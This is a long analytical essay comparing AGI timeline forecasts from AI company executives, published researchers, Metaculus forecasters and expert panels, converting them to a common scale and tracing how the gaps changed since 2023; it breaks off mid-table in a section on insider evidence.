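By late 2026, whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition. Playtech reported that about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it did. That answer is reasonable under the poll's definition, which requires matching a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks, including some unfamiliar ones, but not on every task.

Mathematics is the best evidence for the "yes" side. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was in the news while *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), an informal survey that began with graduate students at MIT, was being prepared. The problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An announced proof still has to be accepted, and the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication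 before it awards a prize. If the proof is right, it would match Amodei's Nobel standard in mathematics and fit Altman's idea that AGI can invent new things.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar tasks, which matter for the Cybernews definition. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the setup it uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9% on a setup with memory features that OpenAI had designed. People can solve every game in the test, so Astra may match them on new games when it has the right support, but that support accounts for more than a third of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize didn't claim that Astra was AGI.

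Amodei's definition also requires the model to work alone for days or weeks, and the evidence for that is weaker. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that they had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often on one-day tasks can't yet do Nobel-level work alone for weeks. So a system that fits "powerful AI" in mathematics doesn't yet fit it in general.

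Whether today's AI meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is a closer call. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI as already writing most of the code at AI companies, but as a few years away from automating most of their research and development. These companies have the best models, the fewest barriers to using them, and work that suits AI unusually well. If AI can't yet do most of the work there, it is hard to believe it can do most valuable work elsewhere, especially since the charter doesn't exclude physical jobs.

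Scientists outside the AI laboratories also stay involved when they use AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work for or with OpenAI, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. When they worked on a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. This fits Hassabis's view that posing the question is the ability AI lacks. But Liao and colleagues measured how people use ChatGPT, not what it could do alone, and a scientist may prefer to choose her own question even if the AI's would be better.

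Today's systems fail the remaining definitions more clearly:

- **LEAP:** the panel's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system that needs help with a day of research doesn't beat a 90th-percentile researcher on 90% of the job. On price, it might already pass.
- **Metaculus:** current models can probably reach the exam and programming scores. The model car is the obvious obstacle, and in July forecasters still put even the weaker question two years away.
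- **HLMI and full automation:** both include physical work, so a robot that can't rewire an old house as well and as cheaply as an electrician is enough to rule them out.
- **Hassabis:** robotics and continual learning are still missing. Nobody can give the Einstein test to the strongest current models, because they have already read about relativity. Somebody would have to train a new model on older text alone.

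Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult, and they measured partial success by splitting human cognition into ten abilities and scoring models on each. RAND's researchers report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The models came out 29 months apart, and a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in early 2029, which is within Hassabis's October range. But two points are a poor basis for a trend, and the abilities still missing may be the hardest ones.

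### Disagreement under a shared definition

Definitions only partly explain why the executives' dates differ, because stricter definitions don't always come with later dates. Huang has the loosest standard and thinks AGI is already here for many tasks, while Hassabis has one of the strictest and gives a later date than Altman or Amodei. But Amodei's standard is also very demanding, and he expects AI to meet it sooner than Hassabis expects AI to meet his. Musk set perhaps the highest bar of all and predicted that AI would reach it within two years, a period that ended in April 2026.

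The independent assessors' dates don't follow the difficulty of their targets either. HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI in most respects, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows five times the cost. Yet the researchers' date for HLMI is 2042 and the LEAP experts' date for AGI is 2050, even though the LEAP experts answered more than a year later, after a period of fast progress. Who answered and how the organisers asked must have mattered more than how hard the target was.

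A better test is to ask people inside and outside an AI laboratory the same question. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's staff and American adults in *The AI expectations gap*, and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Differences in wording can't explain this 52-point gap, though the two groups may have understood "Nobel-level" differently. The adults were members of the public, not AI experts, so the result doesn't show how far the staff differ from informed outsiders.

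Sacher and colleagues also asked about people's own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought the same. This comparison is less useful because the jobs differ, and someone who works in software has good reason to expect more automation of her job than a nurse does. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the adults said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI.

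Experts also disagree when they consider the same question. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the laboratory staff. Kokotajlo and Erdil's forecasts of an intelligence explosion also differ.

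RAND's researchers reached the same conclusion by reviewing published work. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement to definitions, but they also judge that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, "often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk". The closest thing to an experiment they cite is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated the dangers of AI and other technologies. After months of structured discussion, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI.

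## How many years apart are they on a common scale?

No formula converts one definition of AGI into another, so part of the gap between executives and outsiders will stay vague. Arithmetic can correct some other distortions. Executives often give a date without a probability. LEAP's date depends on a condition, and correcting for it widens the gap between LEAP and the executives. The answers in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers were 21 months old on publication, and correcting for their age narrows the gap between the researchers and the executives.

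### Which executive forecasts fit on the scale

A comparison needs a year and a probability from each side. Hassabis gave both when he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. Caparas (2026), in *In Davos, Demis Hassabis bets 50/50 AGI arrives in five years*, takes that to mean 2030, though some people would say 2029. The gaps below are counted from the end of 2030.

Other executives' statements from around January 2025 at best put an upper limit on their medians. Murphy and colleagues collected several of these statements for their paper on LEAP. In January 2025 Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. If "probably" means more than 50%, his median was before that date. In December 2024 Musk put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". His median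 must fall before 2030, but how long before is unknown.

Statements that AGI "could" or "might" come by some year are weaker, and are best read as dates near the early end of the speaker's range. 80,000 Hours did something similar with the company leaders of January 2025. It reported that they expected AGI in two to five years, and its comparison table listed them as giving AGI a 25% chance by 2026, a figure none of them had stated. This reading is too cautious for Amodei, who found it very hard to see how his forecast could take longer than a few years. If he believes that, most of his probability falls within those years, and his date is closer to a median than to a 25% point.

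### Taking the condition out of LEAP's date

The median LEAP expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's published dates assume this happens, so multiplying its probabilities by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a median of about 2057. The 25% date moves from 2039 to about 2042, because an overall chance of 25% needs a conditional chance of 31% (0.25 / 0.8), a quarter of the way from the conditional 25% for 2039 to the 50% for 2050.

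Both converted dates assume that the chance rises in a straight line between the published points. A curve that flattens as it rises would make the median only about a year earlier. The typical expert's answer of 80% affects the median much more. An answer of 90% would put it at about 2053, and 70% would put it at about 2063.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If their forecasts for later years are spread out like the experts', removing the condition also adds seven years, giving about 2054.

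Multiplying one median by another is a shortcut that can give the wrong date. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ines gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2035. Tom gives 80% and 2050, and Ruth gives 40% and 2070. The median answers are 80% and 2050, which convert to an unconditional median of 2057. This is the correct date for the panel because both answers are Tom's and he is the middle forecaster. Ines reaches 50% in the 2030s, and Ruth never does. If Tom and Ruth swapped years, the shortcut would still give 2057, but Tom would still be the middle forecaster and his unconditional median would be after 2070. So the shortcut works when the panelists who are most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely, and the institute could check it, because it has each panelist's answers to both questions.

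The panel's agreement may also come later than AGI itself. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will need three years to accept it should answer 2048. An October 2026 Cybernews poll, reported by Playtech, gives a rough idea of the delay. About a fifth of respondents thought AGI already existed, and the median respondent expected it in three to five years. If respondents accept that AGI exists when they predicted it would, a majority will agree three to five years after the first fifth did. Subtracting that delay from LEAP's date would put AGI itself between 2052 and 2054. This is a guess, because LEAP's definition is more exact than the poll's and its members might converge faster. They could also agree before AGI exists, in which case the correction would go the other way.

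### The dates side by side

The last column shows how many years each 50% date falls after Hassabis's. Blank cells mean no comparable figure is available, and "converted" marks the dates calculated above.

| Who | Date of answers | Target | 25% date | 50% date | Years after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | About January 2025, repeated January 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | | 2030 | 0 |
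| Company leaders, as read by 80,000 Hours | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | | August 2028 | 2 earlier |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | First general AI system | 2029 | 2033 | 3 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | | October 2032 | 2 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | First general AI system | About 2029 | | |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 4 |
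| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | About 2032 | 2047 | 17 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Every task (HLMI) | | 2042 | 12 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | | 2098 | 68 |
| LEAP superforecasters, converted | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | | About 2054 | 24 |
| LEAP experts, converted | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | About 2042 | About 2057 | 27 |
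| Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | First general AI system | 2047 | | |

For most targets, the forecasts differ from Hassabis's by about two years (Metaculus) to more than 25 years (LEAP). For the question about every occupation, the difference is 68 years.

The gaps also depend on which of Hassabis's dates is used. He also spoke at Davos of "five to 10 years", whose midpoint is around 2033. If that midpoint were his median, the gap with Metaculus would vanish, the gap with the researchers' latest date would shrink to nine years, and the gap with LEAP's experts would be about 24 years. If his October 2026 estimate of two to three years were centred on his median, all the gaps would widen by a year or two.

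A gap in years can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. LEAP's converted chance rises by only about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2050 and 2065, so an expert who became ten points more confident would move her median by more than seven years. Metaculus's forecast rises by about six points a year around its median, so the same change would move that median by less than two years.

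Comparing the chances each side gives for a single year avoids this problem. Hassabis gives 50% by the end of 2030. A straight line between the two dates Metaculus's forecasters gave in February 2026 implies about 31%. LEAP's experts are at about 7%, if their chance grows evenly from the survey to 2039. In odds, that is 1 to 1 for Hassabis and about 1 to 13 for the typical LEAP expert, so their disagreement is large on this scale too. Metaculus's forecasters are closer to Hassabis and could reach 50% with evidence about twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not.

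### Comparing answers of the same age

People often compare a new statement with an old survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, used 2047 as the date from the most recent large survey of experts. That was the best published figure, but the survey was from 2023, and AI Impacts had not yet published its newer answers from December 2024.

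The researchers' 50% date in the newer survey was 2042, according to Portfolio, which is 12 years after Hassabis's 2030. His figure dates from about January 2025, within weeks of that survey. Using the older survey's date of 2047 instead would add five years to the gap, making it 17.

This is probably the fairest single comparison available. Both sides gave a 50% date, neither had to guess what a panel would later agree on, and both targets include physical work. HLMI is stricter in one respect, because the machines must also be cheaper than people. The researchers surveyed were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their date would be somewhat later than 2042 without that assumption.

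Other executives' forecasts were further from the researchers' at the time. According to Murphy and colleagues, Amodei expected in January 2025 that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. If those dates were medians, they are 15 or 16 years before the researchers' date of 2042. Altman's forecast was at least 13 years earlier than the researchers'.

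The closest match for late 2026 is the Cybernews poll, taken in the same month that Hassabis gave his estimate of two to three years. The middle respondent answered three to five years, which means late 2029 to late 2031. Hassabis's estimate means late 2028 to late 2029, so the gap is between zero and three years. The poll was small. Its definition was also easier to meet than his, so the same researchers would presumably have given later dates under his definition. Nobody has asked a large sample of researchers the HLMI question since December 2024.

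### Disagreement inside each group

Researchers disagree with each other much more than their combined date differs from Hassabis's. Adamczewski published the raw answers from the 2023 round, before any curve-fitting. AI Impacts had asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI:

| Position among respondents | Years to a 50% chance | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|
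| 15th percentile (early) | 7 | 2030 |
| Middle | 20 | 2043 |
| 85th percentile (late) | 50 | 2073 |

About 15% of these researchers had therefore already given Hassabis's date, or an earlier one, more than a year before he did. AI Impacts asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods. For the ten years to 2033, the median answer was 10%, but the highest 15% of answers were 50% or more. By either measure, Hassabis's date would have been early but well within the range of the researchers' answers. The 15th and 85th percentiles are 43 years apart, more than three times the 12-year gap.

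For full automation, the equivalent figures were 20, 70 and 200 years. The average answer was 784,000 years, which shows how misleading it can be to average people's dates. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found two large clusters of researchers, one giving a probability near zero and the other almost certain. The combined date for that round, 2116, does not reflect the views of either cluster.

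The LEAP panel is similarly divided. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half the variation in its early surveys to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. If the same split holds for the later AGI question, pooling the experts' forecasts would double the variance and multiply the spread by the square root of two. The middle half of the typical expert's forecast runs from 2039 to 2065, or 26 years, so the middle half of the pooled forecast would cover about 37 years, which is wider than the 27-year converted gap with Hassabis.

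An expert's occupation explains little of this. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The subgroups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences, but economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists.

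Wide disagreement within a group doesn't mean the gap between groups is due to chance. Around January 2025, Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all appeared to have a 50% date of 2030 or earlier. If about 15% of researchers held such views, the chance that four researchers picked at random would all hold them would be 0.15 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 2,000. The four men's views aren't independent, because they read each other's statements and compete, and researchers' dates had probably moved earlier by then. Even so, the heads of AI companies are clearly not a random sample of people who know about AI.

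### What is left of the gap

Subtracting 2030 from 2050 gives the familiar gap of 20 years. Removing LEAP's condition widens it to about 27 years, and allowing for a recognition delay of three to five years would then reduce it to 22 to 24. For published researchers, the familiar gap of 17 years falls to 12 when the answers compared date from the same time. The gap between Metaculus's forecasters and Hassabis is about two years and needs almost no correction.

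LEAP's experts and the researchers are therefore about 15 years apart, a wider gap than the one between the researchers and Hassabis. Part of the 15-year gap comes from how the organisers combined the answers. The institute reports the median answer, while AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities. Adamczewski found that averaging gives earlier dates at the low end of the curve for every milestone he plotted. He preferred the median, though with very little confidence. When he used it and also pooled the task and occupation questions, the 2023 survey's 50% date was 2073.

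Arithmetic can't correct for differences in wording. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved by 17 years depending on whether AI Impacts asked for a year or a probability, so the 12-year gap with Hassabis is smaller than the effect of rewording one question. We also can't know what LEAP's experts would have forecast under Hassabis's definition, or what he would have forecast under theirs. Amodei and Altman gave their January 2025 dates without numerical probabilities, so any gap in years between those dates and a survey depends on a guess about what the two men meant.

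## Has the gap narrowed since 2023, and who moved?

The gap between executives and outsiders shrank until early 2025, mostly because outsiders moved their dates earlier. Since then it has probably grown a little, at least between Hassabis and the forecasters on Metaculus.

Changes like these are easy to misread because people sometimes forecast a date and sometimes a number of years. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 will say "seven years" in 2023 and "four years" in 2026. He may sound more excited the second time, but his forecast hasn't changed. Someone who says "two years away" every January is moving his date a year later each time.

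### Published researchers

AI Impacts' surveys (ESPAI) have the longest series. The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio reports that the forecast for machines able to do every task fell from 45 years away to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are simply time that passed, and the other 19 are how much earlier the predicted date became.

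Almost none of that change happened before the summer of 2022. Grace and colleagues give the 2022 date as 2060 and Portfolio gives 2059, probably because of rounding, but either way it had moved by only a year or two since 2016. The two surveys are comparable because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused nearly all the 2016 questions and went to authors at the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by a different team, which collected answers from 296 researchers and recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Its results also suggest that forecasts were stable in the late 2010s, but its date doesn't belong in the table because the team had reworded the definition of HLMI.

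Then the date moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A change in the sample doesn't explain this. AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, but 58% of that year's respondents had published at the original two conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. The format of the question doesn't explain it either. People who are given years and asked for probabilities always produce later dates, but even their 50% point was 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

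The researchers' shorter-range forecasts moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years. The researchers moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. The change was smaller partly because a task already expected within ten years can't move thirteen years closer. Compared with 2016, though, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, while HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Some of those tasks must have slipped because the expected year passed. Even so, the opposite movements are odd, and they suggest that researchers don't base their HLMI date on forecasts of particular abilities. The date may depend more on a general sense of how fast the field is moving, which can change quickly.

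In the next round, in December 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier. The response rate had fallen from 15% to 10%, so a change in who replied may account for some of the shift. But AI Impacts suspects that staff of the leading AI companies were dropping out of the sample, which would have made the date later.

The date for the question about every occupation has been much less steady. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date barely changed, and then 66 years earlier over the next two rounds. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, but changes this large in a date a century away are hard to interpret.

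### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Metaculus forecasters moved first. In 2020 they put general AI about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours, which means around 2070. By 31 October 2022 their median for the stricter question was 2040, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI forecasts. So their date had already moved about thirty years closer when OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

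One of the tournament's teams wrote at the time that the Metaculus date for AGI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months". It mentioned new models such as GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, as well as Gato, a DeepMind model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. The published researchers answered the AI Impacts survey that same summer, and their forecasts had hardly changed since 2016.

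Metaculus's later dates for the stricter question run as follows:

| When | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | About 18 years |
| 2023 | 2039 | About 16 years |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | About 6 years |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6 years 11 months |
| November 2025 | June 2033 | 7 years 7 months |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years 3 months |

During 2025, Metaculus forecasters pushed their date back by about two years. In 2026 they brought it forward by eight months, over roughly the same length of time. For about a year and a half they have put AGI six to eight years away. The 80,000 Hours claim that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years is true of Metaculus only if one starts counting before 2025, as the article acknowledges.

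The median forecast for the easier question, "weakly general AI", was about the same in July 2026 as in October 2022, though it may have moved in between. Hadshar gives the 2022 median as 2028, and the July 2026 median was August 2028. The expected wait therefore fell from about six years to two.

Ajeya Cotra also moved her forecast before ChatGPT's release. Her 2020 model had a median of around 2050 for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

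80,000 Hours reports that the specialist team Samotsvety shortened its forecast considerably between 2022 and January 2023. Hadshar gives the January figures as a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and Grace and colleagues give the median as 2043. The team defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. This is narrower than Metaculus's four tests, although 80,000 Hours compares the two groups directly. 80,000 Hours still used the 2023 forecast when it updated its Metaculus figures in February 2026, so Samotsvety's figures in any recent comparison are three years old.

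After publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, then earlier again, and by November 2026 Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. He and the Metaculus forecasters both moved to later dates, then returned partly or wholly to their earlier ones. Because they follow the same news and read each other, their similar shifts are closer to one observation than two.

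### Superforecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and LEAP began in 2025. The two projects asked different people to forecast different things, so it is hard to infer a trend by comparing their results.

In the tournament, the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. 80,000 Hours says the target matches Metaculus's, but the question text that Hadshar reproduces replaces Metaculus's model-car task with an old Atari game, so the system needs no physical abilities. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047, or about 2054 without LEAP's condition. Their target was probably harder because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters' date therefore moved at least six years earlier, and more if the harder target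 made LEAP's date later.

A closer match is another tournament question, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. LEAP asks whether most of its panel will agree that it exists. Both are forecasts of somebody's verdict, and both can be turned into a chance by 2050:

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 (asked in 2022) | LEAP's panel agrees by 2050 (asked in 2026) |
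|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | Slightly over 40% |
| Experts | 45.5% | 40% |

The LEAP figures have the condition removed. By this measure, the superforecasters' probability doubled in four years, while the experts' fell slightly. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, so their 45.5% could easily reflect who happened to answer. Even so, not every expert group has made the shift from mid-century to near-term dates that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes. The institute's experts gave dates around mid-century before ChatGPT, and they still do.

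The choice of starting point can also make the superforecasters' movement look much larger. In a questionnaire after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would exist by 2070. The institute defined AGI in that questionnaire as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or that had an equally profound effect. Comparing that answer with LEAP's would suggest that superforecasters had moved by decades, but much of the difference comes from the definition.

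LEAP has one result that avoids these problems. In summer 2025 the institute asked its panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on Nate Silver's scale of technologies. It asked them again nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Because the people, the question and the target year were the same, a forecaster who had learned nothing in between should have given the same answer twice.

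The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average level they expected:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who considered a "technology of the century" (level 8) the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from "technology of the decade" (level 7) in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

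This is the clearest evidence that the same people changed their minds, and the change was modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. If those shares describe the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If large moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so small adjustments probably account for much of the average rise.

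It is also evidence about AI's expected impact, not about AGI dates. A panelist who came to believe that AI would matter more by 2040 may have moved her AGI date earlier, or she may have kept it and decided that firms would adopt AI faster.

### Executives

Executives' early statements are vaguer than the surveys, and most executives later changed both the capability they were predicting and the date. In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote on the company's website that AI might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. That month Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal festival that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In August Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation.

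| Who | 2023 | January 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Conceivable by 2033 | "Probably" before January 2029 | By the end of 2026 (August) |
| Amodei | 2025 or 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | Early 2027 to early 2028, perhaps later (January) |
| Hassabis | Possibly by 2033 | 50% by 2030 | Late 2028 to late 2029 (October) |

Altman has moved furthest. "Conceivable" suggests that 2033 was at the early end of his range in 2023, so his median was presumably later, and by 2026 he was promising a system within months. But he promised a system that he himself would consider AGI, which is an easier standard to meet than exceeding experts in most fields, so some of the movement may come from the change in definition.

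Amodei is the only one of the three whose date has moved later. The middle of his range went from early 2026 to around the middle of 2027. He said "two or three years" in 2023 and "one to two years, maybe a little longer" in 2026, so the wait shortened by only about one year in the two and a half years between the statements. It would be unfair to call this a slip, because the 2023 forecast was for a model that sounds well educated for an hour, while the 2026 forecast was for a far more capable one that is better than people at everything. His expected dates for the two may not have changed.

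Musk changed his date more abruptly. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he expected AI smarter than people in five or six years, or 2028 to 2029. Nine months later he told Tangen that AI would probably surpass the smartest human within two years, or by the spring of 2026. By December 2024 he was talking about AI that exceeds all humans combined, and was nearly certain it would exist by 2030.

### One pair, step by step

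The gap at any point is the outsiders' date minus the executive's. It shrinks when the outsiders' date moves earlier and grows when the executive's does. When both move, the change in the gap is the outsiders' movement minus the executive's.

Hassabis and Metaculus are the best pair to compare, because Hassabis has given a probability and Metaculus has dates for all three periods. When Metaculus gives only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

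| Period | Metaculus | Hassabis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2039 | May 2033 | About 6 years |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | End of 2030 | About half a year |
| July to October 2026 | October 2032 | Spring 2029 | About 3½ years |

The gap between the Metaculus forecast and Hassabis's shrank by about five and a half years between 2023 and early 2025, because the Metaculus forecast moved eight years earlier while his moved only about two and a half years earlier. By autumn 2026 the gap had widened again by about three years, as the Metaculus forecast moved about a year and a quarter later and his moved about a year and three-quarters earlier.

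The 2023 row is the weakest because it treats May 2033, the far end of Hassabis's "maybe within a decade", as his median. If his median was already 2030, he didn't move before 2025, the original gap was eight and a half years, and the change in Metaculus's forecast closed eight of those years. The 2026 row treats the middle of his two-to-three-year estimate as a median, although he attached no probability to it. If he meant only that AGI might come that soon, he may not have moved, and the gap is about two years.

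The same method gives a smaller change for the published researchers. Their date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024, while Hassabis's moved zero to three years earlier, so the gap narrowed by two to five years, to 12. The researchers' much larger jump came before October 2023. If Hassabis had held the same view in 2022 as in 2023, that jump alone would have narrowed the gap by 13 years. The change since 2024 can't be calculated the same way because AI Impacts hasn't published a later round. A Cybernews poll that Playtech reported in October 2026 had a middle answer of three to five years, but it used an easier definition and a far smaller sample than ESPAI. Adding it to the ESPAI series would show a drop of about a decade that may never have happened.

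Researchers' forecasts moved earlier mostly in 2023. Metaculus forecasts made most of their move before ChatGPT and a second, smaller one by early 2025. The shift back to later dates in 2025 is visible only among people who update often, on Metaculus and at the AI Futures Project. Nobody knows whether researchers more widely would also have moved their dates later.

### Why the outsiders moved

Surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains the researchers' shift well, since both were released between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code only in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, when models could arguably do it already. But Grace and colleagues point out that the same months also brought two widely signed open letters about AI's dangers and the first serious efforts at regulation. The publicity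 and the change in mood might have moved researchers' dates too. The date for HLMI changed by 13 years while the date for the average task changed by only one, which suggests that mood mattered.

The earlier move on Metaculus can't have been a response to ChatGPT. Forecasters there seem to have reacted to the research models that preceded it, which AI researchers had presumably also seen. Researchers may be slower to revise their dates after a striking result, perhaps because few of them spend much time thinking about dates. Only 7.6% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive.

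Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in the autumn of 2024. That timing fits the low point on Metaculus and the researchers' five-year move in December, but it doesn't explain why Metaculus's date moved later during 2025 while those models kept improving. The forecasters may have overreacted at first. Another possible explanation is the stricter question's physical test, since better reasoning does little for a robot that has to assemble a model car. If robotics had become the slowest requirement, the forecasters could have been impressed by reasoning models and still have moved their date later.

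The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown faster since 2024 than it did before, which should have moved forecast dates earlier throughout 2025. Forecasters who rely on that trend returned to early dates only in 2026, and LEAP's panel raised its estimate of AI's impact over the same months. Perhaps forecasters need to see about a year of faster growth before they stop treating it as temporary.

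Outsiders may also have copied insiders, which would make the narrowing much weaker evidence. The tournament's teams openly relied on other people's forecasts. One wrote that it might be wise to "defer somewhat to those who have put a lot of thought" into the question, and named Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community. The same team also cited AI Impacts' survey and the falling Metaculus dates as reasons to expect AGI sooner. These sources are mostly other outsiders. When one of them changes its forecast, the others have a reason to follow, so a shift that began with a few people can look like a consensus.

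LEAP may contain some of this too. In summer 2025 its superforecasters expected less impact from AI than its experts did, by 0.36 of a level, and nine months later the difference was 0.17. The institute had published the first results in the meantime, so the superforecasters could have deliberately moved towards the experts. They could equally have seen the same new models as the experts and drawn the same conclusion.

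There is less sign that outsiders copied executives. In 2025 Amodei and Altman publicly predicted AGI within a few years, but Metaculus's forecasters moved their date later. The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. In May, Hassabis suggested that AGI might come around 2030 or sooner, partly because of progress with agents, and by July Metaculus's date was earlier than it had been the previous November. The forecasters could see the same progress, so they may not have been following him.

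## Do executives know something outsiders do not?

Some of the progress that brought Hassabis's date forward in 2026 was visible to everyone, because companies were selling agents to the public. But he had presumably also seen models that nobody outside Alphabet had used. If insiders have better evidence, their earlier dates may be better informed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, makes a version of this argument when it says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that "we need direct evidence from within AI companies".

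The argument has three premises:

1. Companies have evidence that outsiders lack, namely unreleased models and records of how much AI speeds up their own research.
2. This evidence bears on when AGI will arrive.
3. Outsiders who saw it would move their dates close to the executives' dates.

If all three are true, publishing the evidence would close the gap. If outsiders would still disagree after seeing it, the gap must have another cause.

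### How strong the hidden evidence would have to be

Lena, an imaginary forecaster, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, or odds of 1 to 9. Hassabis gives it 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, Lena multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2030 as it is if AGI won't. To reach Hassabis's odds, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.

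The percentages in this table are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

| What Lena learns | Chance if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
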